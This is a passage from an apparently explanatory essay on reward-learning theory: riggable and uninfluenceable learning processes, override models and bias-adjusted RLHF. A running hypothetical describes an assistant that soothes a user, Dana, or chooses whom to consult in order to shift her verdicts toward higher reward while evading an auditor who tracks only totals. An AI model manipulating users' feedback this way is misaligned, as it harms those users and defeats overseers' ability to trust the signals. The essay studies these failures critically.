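which is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. If both careers are equally likely, e is half the banker reward function plus half the doctor one. Write hₘ for whatever has happened so far and ξ for the learner's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to different environments at the start. The learning process is unriggable if, for every hₘ, the expected value of e,

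Σ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(h),

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

An unriggable learner can find out which reward function to adopt, but it can't make any of them more likely. Honest belief has the same property. If you already know that asking a question will on average raise your confidence in something, you should raise your confidence now. The child in the bottom row breaks this rule, since asking the mother will certainly produce "banker" and asking the father will certainly produce "doctor".

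Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to each thing the learner might do. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η links environments to reward functions, so that

ρ(R | h) = Σ η(R | μ) × P(μ | h, ξ),

summed over environments. The state of the world settles which reward function is right, and the history matters only as evidence about the state of the world. In the top row there are two possible worlds, one where both parents favour banking and one where both favour medicine. Asking either parent tells the child which world it lives in.

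The middle row has the same chances as the top row but fails the stricter condition. Suppose each possible world had its own right career. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, without knowing what the father would have said. So banking must be right in the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But a child who asked the father in that world would become certain that medicine was right. Banking and medicine can't both be right, so the child isn't learning a fact that existed before the question.

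The child never changes a parent's mind. People disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a value learner can often consult either a strict judge or a lenient one. Suppose Dana's sister thinks that 25 evenings of television are obviously a lapse, while Dana's flatmate thinks people should do as they like after work. An assistant that treats the first opinion it gets as final can settle the matter by asking the flatmate first. The flatmate knows all the facts and answers sincerely, so anyone checking the conversation for deception would find none.

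Letting the learner choose its wording can have the same effect. *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that lets users into the private part of a forum if they know the password. The process is unriggable if the bot can only ask for the password. But if the bot can send any message and is rewarded for admitting people, it gains by telling users the password while nominally asking for it. The question "Were those evenings a mistake, or did you just need the rest?" also suggests an answer while asking for one, though more mildly.

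A designer could fix the parent problem by declaring in advance that the mother's answer is the right one, whoever the child asks. The father's opinion would then count only as evidence of hers. This process is uninfluenceable under all three beliefs, as long as the child can't change what the mother would say. But the designer has to choose whose standard applies, and the definition of "uninfluenceable" provides no basis for that choice. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a robot that can consult an adult or an infant who answers at random. "Find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, but so are "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "ask the infant".

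### Passing the test on average

In all three rows of the table, the child uses the same rule of believing the first parent it asks. Only its beliefs about the parents differ. So the update rule alone isn't enough to tell whether a system's learning process is riggable, and a process that is unriggable today may become riggable once the system knows more.

The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows how easily this happens. Suppose the child believes that each parent is equally likely to say either thing, then finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will recommend banking to 0.9 and reveals nothing about the father. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking him is still worth 5.5, so the child asks her. If such a diary could turn up, the process was never unriggable, because unriggability has to hold at every point in every history.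 If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would have done no harm, since it would have changed the child's expectations of both answers equally.

A value learner would normally find the diary, because it is supposed to learn how people think, including how Dana's sister and flatmate tend to judge other people's evenings. A system that doesn't yet know who is strict and who is lenient has no reason to prefer one of them, but it acquires a reason as it gets better at its job.

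An unriggable process can also go wrong without any new information. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays White, with a reward function that gives 1 point if White wins, and on tails it plays Black, with one that gives 1 point if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to swap the reward functions and then lose deliberately.

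*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compares these definitions with a related framework by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggested that the difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes resembles the difference between two ways of measuring a treatment's effect. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, which might still help half the patients and harm the other half, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. The chess agent changes its reward function whichever way the coin lands, and the two changes cancel out.

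In the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of alignment research, Rohin Shah gave a version that involves asking people. Sandra, a student, has to get project deadlines from her teacher, Trisha. Sandra doesn't know which projects will be hard, but she could manipulate Trisha into giving late deadlines to the hard ones and early deadlines to the easy ones, without changing the overall mix of early and late deadlines.

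Dana's assistant could do this with verdicts. Suppose half of all months bring a good writing course, so the assistant can score 10 for the novel and 2 for television, and the other half bring a good new series, which reverses the scores. Left alone, Dana calls the television a mistake half the time in either kind of month, and the assistant averages 6. Now suppose the assistant can influence Dana only by signing Dana up, before knowing which kind of month is coming, for a newsletter that promotes whatever is on offer. If it does, Dana comes to want the novel in months with a course and television in months with a series. The assistant then averages 10, but Dana still says "mistake" half the time, so an auditor who tracked only that frequency would see no change.

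### What the theorems guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the world settles the right reward function, the learner's expectation of what it will eventually learn is an average over possible worlds, weighted by how likely each one is given the evidence so far. That average does not depend on the learner's future policy.

They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that we allow enough possible environments. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" as often as it would from two parents with independent opinions, but now there is a single fact for it to discover,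 which is the ghost's opinion.

The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the paper's own construction for the two independent parents gives the child aims that are hard to read as an account of what it ought to do with its life. In the world where both parents say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker one minus 0.5 times the doctor one. In a world where they disagree, it is half of each. The arithmetic works because a child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either kind of world, and the two reward functions average to exactly the banker one.

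The substitute process also has the same best policy as the original, so it keeps the original's faults. For example, the chess process has an uninfluenceable substitute, but the best policy under it is still to swap and deliberately lose the game. Building this substitute requires allowing worlds in which the coin would land heads if the agent swapped and tails if it didn't, which real coins don't do. Calling a process uninfluenceable therefore means little until the designer specifies which environments are possible.

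The remaining theorem is about how badly a riggable process can behave. In the earlier example, the child accepts a 1-point penalty to ask the mother instead of the father.

| | Asks the mother | Asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor reward function | 0 | 1 |

In each row, asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother. The child asks the mother anyway because it compares the 9 at the top left with the 1 at the bottom right. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, since the child's choice is worse under every reward function it might adopt.

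They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward in this way. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. To prove this, they build a table like the one above. If a process is riggable, at some point two actions lead to different expected reward functions. They choose replacements so that every candidate function scores the first action one point below the second. They also set the levels so that the function expected after the first action gives that action 1, while the function expected after the second gives the second action 0. The learner compares 1 with 0 and takes the first action, although every candidate scores the second one point higher.

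Some riggable processes waste no reward as they stand. Without the penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother loses nothing by either standard. The theorem means that the structure of a riggable process doesn't prevent waste, so avoiding it depends on the scores. An unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty under any relabelling, but this guarantee is weak, since the chess agent meets it even though it deliberately loses its games.

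### Dana's verdict as a ruling and as evidence

Dana's assistant, as described so far, treats the verdict as a ruling that sets the assistant's aim, whatever Dana wanted before. If the assistant leaves Dana alone, the expected reward function is 0.8 × novel + 0.2 × series. If it soothes Dana for a week, the expected reward function is 0.2 × novel + 0.8 × series. The learning process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on what the assistant does.

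Suppose instead that Dana wants only one of the two things throughout the month, and that the assistant treats the verdict as evidence about which one it is. The assistant starts out 80% sure that Dana wants the novel. As before, it scores 2 for serving the right want if that is the novel, and 10 if it is the series. It scores 0 for serving the wrong one. If the assistant leaves Dana alone, Dana's verdict is always accurate. If it soothes Dana, Dana says yes only a quarter of the time when they want the novel, and never when they want the series.

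| | Left alone | Soothed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Dana says yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that Dana wants the novel, after a yes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Dana wants the novel, after a no | 0 | 0.75 |
| Expected reward function | 0.8 × novel + 0.2 × series | 0.8 × novel + 0.2 × series |
| Expected score | 3.6 | 2.4, or 1.4 after the cost of soothing |

Soothing changes Dana's answers as much as it did before, but it no longer changes the expected reward function. A "no" from a soothed Dana is weak evidence, so the assistant discounts it. It then chooses the series, worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, over the novel, worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which makes its expected score 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.4. Soothing now lowers the assistant's score by 2.2 points, whereas it raised the score by 3.8 when the verdict was a ruling.

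The assistant would do better not to ask at all than to soothe Dana and then ask. Always serving the series would score 0.2 × 10 = 2. A soothed verdict would add only 0.4 to that, and soothing subtracts 1, while an honest verdict would add 1.6 with nothing subtracted. An honest verdict would be at least as useful as a soothed one with other numbers too, because a soothed verdict is an honest verdict with noise added. The assistant could add that noise itself by taking Dana's honest answer and changing three yeses in four to a no.

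An assistant of this kind may still have reasons to influence the conversation. If Dana gives misleading answers in front of the flatmate out of embarrassment, the assistant gains by asking in private. It has this incentive because it will learn more about what Dana wants, which seems like the right reason to influence the conversation.

The calculation assumes that Dana has a fixed want, which her verdict is evidence of, and that the assistant knows how soothing affects her answers and accounts for this when it updates. A designer can't take either assumption for granted. If the assistant uses this knowledge to plan but takes every "no" at face value when it updates, it is treating the verdict as a ruling rather than as evidence, and it again has an incentive to soothe her.

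Shah thinks this mismatch is the underlying problem. In his example, a robot has a fixed rule that if Alice eats an apple, she likes apples. Alice clearly prefers apples to bananas. But the robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that it should fetch apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever Alice liked. He attributes this to designers training the part of the system that acts while leaving the update rule fixed, so the acting part learns to exploit the rule. He would train both together, as in an assistance game, where a person and a machine share a goal that the machine doesn't know at the start.

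Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that training both parts of the system together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both parts correctly predict that a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. If the system assumes that people know their own wants and are trying to communicate them, it has to find a reward function that fits both facts. One possibility is that the person dislikes heroin when asked first and likes it when forced. The system can then conclude that it should use force, without either part tricking the other. Shah answered that he had only meant that an optimal policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning relative to its prior, and he agreed that a bad prior or update rule can lead to disaster in other ways.

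### Manipulation without rigging

Koen Holtman, who also works on the incentives of artificial agents, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the paper. In his example, the reward function counts how often the system's teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function probability 1 whatever happens. The system cannot change its reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. Yet the system has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that makes people smile. Holtman concluded that the paper's mathematical approach would probably fail without further constraints, perhaps added by modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

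The objection is correct that the definition protects the reward function from the learner but doesn't protect the person. Whether that matters for verdicts depends on what the reward function scores. If it scores progress on Dana's novel, the assistant gets no reward for manipulating Dana's opinion of their evenings. If it scores how content Dana is with their evenings, soothing Dana is rewarded from the first day, even if the assistant learned honestly that it should care about contentment.

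Armstrong found a closely related gap that affects the verdicts themselves. A single reward function can be defined to give the novel score if Dana says yes at the end of the month and the series score if Dana says no. An assistant that is certain of this function has nothing left to learn, so its process is uninfluenceable. It will still soothe Dana exactly as the original assistant did, because both receive the same score for every history. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from such a combined reward function whether the process behind it was riggable, and they limit their claims to the process.

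People have wants of the same form as the combined function. Armstrong's example is medical consent. A patient may want an operation only if they agree to it, so a system that serves this patient has a reason to persuade them to agree. A good doctor would do some of this persuading but not all of it. The definition of rigging doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of persuasion, because the patient's want is fixed throughout.

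Even a system that serves a fixed and sensible preference may manipulate what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines assistance games in which neither the machine nor the person sees everything. The machine can have several reasons to interfere with the person's observations, including that the person decides irrationally. An assistant that was sure Dana wanted to write but couldn't resist a trailer might hide the trailers. Dana may be grateful or resentful, but the assistant hasn't rigged what it learns about Dana, because it was already sure of both points.

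Both conditions also depend on the learner's prior, so they describe the world as the learner believes it to be. If an assistant's prior rules out conversation changing Dana's verdicts, its learning process could count as uninfluenceable even if conversation does change them. The assistant would have no reason to soothe Dana to change the answer. But if it soothed Dana for another reason, such as keeping the chat pleasant, it would treat the altered verdict as fact. Holtman also warned that a prior that rules out real influence may lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour.

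The definition provides a precise test for one kind of failure, in which a system gains by choosing what it will learn. Ordinary designs fail this test, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, since the system can influence those people. They offer a general fix that uses the verdict a person would have given if the system had behaved differently, but it requires designers to decide a great deal in advance.

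That is awkward, because many researchers want systems to keep learning from people so that designers don't have to settle everything in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists online learning of preferences among the possible remedies for badly specified reward functions. Designers would give feedback as the system acts, and the system would ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Such a system could correct its designers' mistakes in the reward function, but each correction would come from people it can influence. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers would first have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply. For Dana's assistant, they would have to define when a question about last month's television becomes reassurance.

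## Could the system recognise a manipulated verdict and discount it?

A value learner is supposed to model people's errors, so it could treat a verdict that it had influenced as an error and discount it. Dana's assistant did this when it took verdicts as evidence, but only because the example assumed that soothing distorts her answer without changing what she wants. An assistant that had to work this out by watching Dana could explain her behaviour equally well by supposing that the talk about rest changed what she wants and that her "no" is accurate.

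### A world with a switch

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) build a small model of this ambiguity in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their paper on planner-reward pairs. They add an on/off switch to every situation in the person's world, which doubles the number of situations. The system decides once, at the start, whether to turn the switch on. The switch never changes afterwards and affects only how the person behaves. When it is off, the person follows their ordinary policy. When it is on, they follow the policy that best serves a reward function Rᵃ that the system chooses at the start. Turning the switch on can stand for propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery, and the model sets no limit on how well these work.

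The blog post *Rationality and overriding human preferences a combined model* gives a numerical example. A machine can secretly inject someone with heroin. If it does, the person then chooses more heroin, and if it doesn't, the person chooses a feast. One candidate reward function counts only enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people generally accept as genuine, and gives the feast 1/2 and heroin 0. A "twisted" one counts only enjoyment if there was no injection but any pleasure if there was, so heroin after an injection scores 1. There are also two candidate planners, one that is always rational and one that is rational without the injection but chooses heroin after being injected, whatever the person wants.

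Three combinations predict what the person does.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the injected person | Score for injecting | Score for not injecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Twisted | They reason well and now want heroin | 1 | 1/2 |
| Overridden by the injection | Twisted | They can't help choosing heroin, which happens to be what they now want | 1 | 1/2 |
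| Overridden by the injection | Enjoyment | They still want the feast but can't act on it | 0 | 1/2 |

The fourth combination, a rational planner with the enjoyment function, fails because it predicts a feast after the injection. A machine should inject if it accepts either of the first two rows, but not if it accepts the third. The post adds that we could even model people as heroin-maximisers who are irrational whenever nobody injects them.

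All three rows predict the same behaviour, so choosing between them takes a normative assumption. Asking the person doesn't help, because a policy covers everything they do, including what they say. With the switch on, their answer to "Was that a mistake?" is part of the behaviour that the system chose. If the injected person says that the heroin was no mistake, this counts as the truth under the first two rows and as a symptom under the third.

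### Overriding as lost value

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret, which here means the value someone loses compared with the best they could have had. Given a pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, the system overrides R when it puts the person in a situation where their policy has high regret for R.

If R is the enjoyment function, the injected person gets 0 when 1/2 was available, so the regret is 1/2. If R is the twisted function, they get the full 1 and the regret is 0. The definition therefore measures overriding only after somebody has settled on a pair, and it provides no basis for choosing one. A system that had settled on the first row could check its own conduct carefully and find nothing wrong.

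The definition also covers more than most people would call overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it has no natural zero, so a system that fails to help someone become perfectly rational is overriding their reward function too. By this measure, an assistant that does nothing while the man with the alarm presses snooze for the third time has overridden his wish to catch the train. The blog post accepts this because a machine that knew what we wanted and didn't help would be failing at its job. That seems right as a standard of usefulness, but it makes regret a poor detector of manipulation, because pushing someone into a mistake and leaving them to make it can produce the same amount of regret. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the main thing missing is any notion of "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

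*Rationality and overriding human preferences a combined model* also suggests testing whether the person's behaviour still depends on what they want. A merely incompetent person would act differently if they wanted something else, even if they never got it, while someone whose preferences a machine has overridden would act the same way whatever they wanted.

This test seems better suited to verdicts. In the earlier example, Dana's want made a difference of 1 to the chance of a yes before soothing and 0.25 after it, so the verdict depended much less on the want. But to calculate this, the assistant has to know how Dana would answer with a want that Dana may not have. That depends on Dana's planner, which the assistant can't determine from Dana's behaviour.

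### When a one per cent chance is enough

The system may override a person even if it nearly reaches the right answer and is 99% sure that they would still want what they wanted before.

Let ε be the probability that the system gives to the twisted reward function, under which an overridden person really does come to want whatever they now pursue. It gives probability 1 − ε to the unchanged function R. The two functions agree when the switch is off, so leaving a fully rational person alone is worth V\*(R), the best possible score by R. Overriding them is worth

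ε × V\*(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × V(R | πᵃ),

where V\*(Rᵃ) is the best possible score by the new reward function, and V(R | πᵃ) is what the person's life scores by the old one while they pursue the new one.

Take ε = 0.01. Left alone, the person scores 50 by their true reward function. Overridden, they score 49.6 by that function and 100 by the altered one. Overriding is then worth

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.6 = 1 + 49.104 = 50.104,

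which is more than 50. The system has recognised the manipulation and discounted the new want by a factor of a hundred, and it still comes out ahead.

The system chooses Rᵃ, which makes numbers like these easier to find. If it chose R itself, overriding a rational person would be worth exactly 50, the same as leaving them alone. To do better, it needs the kind of undemanding new want described earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a small chance that God exists. An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't prevent this, because the system's beliefs can stay at 99 to 1 whether or not it turns the switch on.

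How worried should we be? The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and some of them look easier to give up than others.

The first is the size of ε. With these scores the system breaks even when ε is about 0.8%, and at 0.5% overriding is worth only 49.852. Armstrong and Mindermann also hold ε fixed while the system searches for the most convenient Rᵃ. A more careful prior would give each possible new want its own probability, and a very low one to "Dana now wants whatever is easiest to supply". This would defeat the argument if the probabilities fell faster than the payoffs rose, but someone would have to make sure that they did.

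The argument also compares 100 points of one want with 50 points of another. If the designer rescaled both reward functions to have a maximum of 50, overriding a rational person could never be worth more than 50 points. This is the rescaling discussed earlier, and it has the same drawbacks.

Whether the override is worthwhile also depends on how much it damages the person's old wants. With the other numbers unchanged, it is no longer worthwhile if it lowers the score under the true reward function by more than about 0.5 points out of 50. Brain surgery would probably lower the score by more than that, but a small change in how someone feels about their evenings might not.

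The designer could also set ε to zero, so that wants the system produced never count. This removes the gain for a fully rational person. But it also means that if the assistant recommends a book and Dana discovers a lasting love of astronomy, the assistant must treat her new interest as a malfunction.

### People who are not fully rational

The case so far has been a favourable one, because a fully rational person leaves the system no room for improvement. Suppose instead that someone scores 40 by their own reward function when 50 is possible. The system can set Rᵃ equal to R and make them pursue their own wants perfectly, which gains 10 points even if ε is zero. Under the regret definition, leaving the person alone would be an override and this change would not.

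This matters for verdicts because R is only the system's estimate. Someone changed to pursue that estimate would presumably also judge their choices by it. If the estimate was wrong, their later verdicts would all agree with it, and the system would have lost its best chance of discovering the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their argument the darker side of one in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies when a robot should disobey. In that paper's model, a person who knows what they want gives a series of orders, and a robot that doesn't know decides whether to follow each one. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot does better by estimating what the person wants from all the orders so far and acting on that estimate, because it can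 then notice mistaken orders. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot's advantage over blind obedience grew as it learned, and it ended up following only the orders that were best. When the person was more erratic, the eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach.

A verdict resembles an order in this respect, so the result supports the idea that a value learner should sometimes overrule a verdict. It doesn't show that a system can correct for its own influence, because in the version of the model that Milli and colleagues analyse, the robot's actions don't affect later orders and the person's errors are random. Soothing, however, pushes Dana's errors in one direction. A robot that treated these errors as random would grow more confident with every verdict without getting closer to the truth.

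Milli and colleagues' findings about robots with faulty models are more relevant. Such a robot follows an order only if some reward function in its model would make that order the best one. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had obeyed blindly. Including extra, irrelevant considerations does much less harm. Suppose the model leaves out self-determination, as Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism does. When Dana says "stop trying to change my mind", the assistant has no way to represent a wish to be left alone, so the order looks like a mistake.

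Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing considerations. The robot first obeys every order for a while (ten orders in their simulation). It treats each order as if it were the first it had heard, and counts how often its own estimate would have led it to take the action ordered. If the match is poor, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. A robot with this check did better than the original when considerations were missing, and just as well when they weren't. For verdicts, the check would work best before the system has had any influence on the person, because answers it had already steered to suit its model would pass.

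They advise that robots should err on the side of obedience until the models improve. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong, so operators should not always accept a refusal. This is sensible advice about orders that the machine had no part in shaping. But Dana's original assistant would readily follow it, because obeying the soothed "no" is how it gets its 10 points.

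### Asking whether the answer was sound

A system that can't tell a sound verdict from a manipulated one could ask people for second-order verdicts, but Armstrong pointed out that this leads to a regress. *Normative assumptions* illustrates the regress with a database of lies and half-truths, which people label so that a machine can learn which statements to ignore. If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", we have much the same reason to doubt their claim that they were telling the truth. Armstrong grants that a definition of human values built from statements, and statements about statements, would be of some use, but he expects it to go badly wrong in unusual cases. A capable system influencing someone's opinions seems to be such a case.

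The override model shows why adding more levels of questions doesn't help. With the switch on, every answer the person gives comes from the policy that the system chose, including the answer to "Was your last answer sound?" and to any further question about that answer.

This problem can arise without manipulation, because people's assessments of themselves also depend on what has happened to them. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives the example of a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists could report freely from the United States. The figure was 73% when respondents were first asked about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union. Depending on the order, the same person could presumably have given either answer and sincerely defended it afterwards as their considered view. A system that chooses the order of its questions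 may therefore influence both a person's answer and their second-order verdict on it.

### Where the regress might stop

People do stop asking at some point, and a designer might be able to stop there too. Nearly everyone would agree, before any system had a chance to influence them, that a verdict doesn't count if somebody obtained it by drugging the person or lying to them about what happened. They would be judging the method rather than the answer, so they could rule out a drugged verdict from Dana without knowing whether Dana wants to write.

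Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few normative assumptions like these can settle many cases, since it is simpler to suppose that most displays of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately. Similarly, a designer could stipulate that drugs override the planner, which picks out the third row of the heroin table. The system might then extend this assumption to hypnosis or sleep deprivation without further help.

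Discounting manipulated verdicts would still not be enough. Suppose the assistant gives no weight to wants that it creates with drugs, but already believes that Dana wants to write. It could gain by drugging Dana into writing every evening. The designer has to forbid the method as well as discount the verdicts it produces.

The larger difficulty is that not all cases are clear. *How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, though extreme manipulation is different enough that banning particular practices might help, especially if the system's abilities are limited. Good explanations and good manipulations both simplify, leave things out and put the important points first, and a manipulation can consist entirely of true statements. The only difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.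 That is hard to measure, and rewarding a system for producing understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind.

Soothing is one of these unclear cases. People do need rest and most would-be novelists never finish, so the assistant may not have lied to Dana, and a kind friend might have said the same things.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a range of definitions of manipulation and finds none that separates it from good counsel. According to the post, people choose between the two words partly by whether they like what is happening. A system could learn this general sense of good and bad influence from people and respect it. But that sense can drift, and a system with other aims might shift it gradually while classing everything it did as helpful advice. The post adds that people should ideally judge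 an influence beforehand, since someone who has been brainwashed will be very happy about it afterwards.

The failure of these attempts doesn't prove that no definition exists, and rough human judgement might be good enough in most cases. But I expect it to work much better against a system with no stake in the answer than against one that gains from influence, because the second has a reason to look for methods that nobody thought to ban.

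### Adjusting the weight of each answer

Recent work on training language models offers a partial, practical version of discounting. Developers commonly show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. The usual formula gives the probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 as

logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and β is the person's assumed rationality. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If β is close to zero, the formula predicts a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so the choice tells the learner almost nothing. Developers normally use one value of β for everybody.

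Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the discount takes hold and k is how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Because the judge looks at the choice as well as the question, someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps their full weight.

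The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated human feedback with three biased choices for every sound one. A model trained on this feedback with a fixed β gave the right answer about 2% of the time. The same model trained with the adjusted β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

The method's benefit depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. It improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and calculated that the adjustment would still do slightly more good than harm.

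If the judge detected that the assistant had influenced Dana's verdict, the verdict would lose most of its weight under this method, and the assistant would gain little from having soothed Dana. But the judge checks for errors such as anchoring or the gambler's fallacy in questions that have a correct answer, and Dana's reply, "No, I needed the rest", contains no fallacy. A judge that saw only the question and the reply would have no evidence of influence. It would also need to see the preceding week of conversation and have a standard for which kinds of reassurance are acceptable.

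Random noise is also an easier test than deliberate manipulation. A system that gained from influencing verdicts would learn to use whatever kinds of influence the judge missed, so the judge's errors would be concentrated where they did the most damage. The judge could barely detect four of the biases, so such blind spots exist even when nobody is looking for them.

A change in Dana's general standard would cause a different problem, because it affects all of Dana's verdicts. Even a suspicious judge might lower the weight of every verdict by the same amount. That would achieve very little, because the learner can make up for a smaller β by scaling up the rewards, without changing how novels and television rank. The experiment is consistent with this, as fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all gave similarly poor results. Milli and colleagues had proved a similar result for a robot that adopts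 whichever reward function makes the orders most likely. Its actions don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the person to be, as long as it assumes the same level throughout. The method works only if there are some sound verdicts to give more weight to. A learner with firm beliefs from before the influence began could at least fall back on those.

The same regress appears here. For some biases, the judge systematically mistook the sound answer for the biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias, and those labels are second-order verdicts. Relying on them is fairly harmless when the question is whether a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts, but would be less so for a judgement about Dana's evenings. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what people really prefer. Their defence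 is that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly, but no such experiments have established how many evenings of television are too many.

Evidence about how someone reached a verdict might help where the verdict alone doesn't. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines people who pay limited attention when comparing options. An even split between two options may mean that people like them equally or that nobody looked closely, so choices alone can't separate the reward from the attention. In a visual comparison task, response times and gaze gave information about the process that the choices did not. A value learner could use signals like these to give less weight to a hasty verdict from Dana at eleven at night. These signals would help less against the soothing, because Dana might think about the question for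 a long time, with full attention, and still say no.

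## How easily do people's verdicts on their own mistakes change, and have AI systems changed them?

The examples so far have assumed that Dana's verdict changes as easily as required. A week of soothing cut the chance of a yes from 0.8 to 0.2, but those numbers were made up, and real people might be much more stubborn. Psychologists and economists have tested this for decades by asking people to reconsider their own choices. Most of their experiments involve no machine, but a few recent ones do.

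### Arguing people out of a choice

Suppose you hold one of 100 numbered lottery tickets and must choose between a safe and a risky option in each of two problems.

| | Ticket 1 pays | Tickets 2 to 11 pay | Tickets 12 to 100 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Problem A, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Problem B, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
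| Problem B, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take. If you cover up that column, the two problems are identical. The sure-thing principle, a rule in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, therefore requires the same choice in both problems, safe or risky. Many people take the safe option in A and the risky one in B. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised the puzzle, thought this was reasonable, because only problem A offers a guaranteed fortune.

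Savage broke his own rule for rational choice when he first met Allais's puzzle. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, though Allais never accepted that it was one. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines how Savage changed his mind.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky turned this dispute into an experiment in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people problems of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

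Economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real money. People who had followed the rule read Allais's argument for breaking it, and people who had broken it read Savage's argument for following it.

| First choice, and the argument people then read | Kept to the rule the second time | Broke the rule the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule, then read the case against it (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
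| Broke the rule, then read the case for it (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people breaking the rule rose only from 60 to 61, but 65 people, or 44%, had switched between breaking and following it. Anyone who tracked only the total would wrongly conclude that the arguments had no effect, the same error made by the auditor who counted how often Dana said "mistake".

The two groups of switchers cancelled out because the experimenters argued with everybody. If they had argued only with the people who broke the rule, and the others had chosen as before, 28 people (19%) would have ended up breaking it. If they had argued only with the people who kept to it, 93 (63%) would have ended up breaking it. An adviser that could choose whom to argue with could have pushed the rate to either figure, using only arguments that serious economists have made in good faith.

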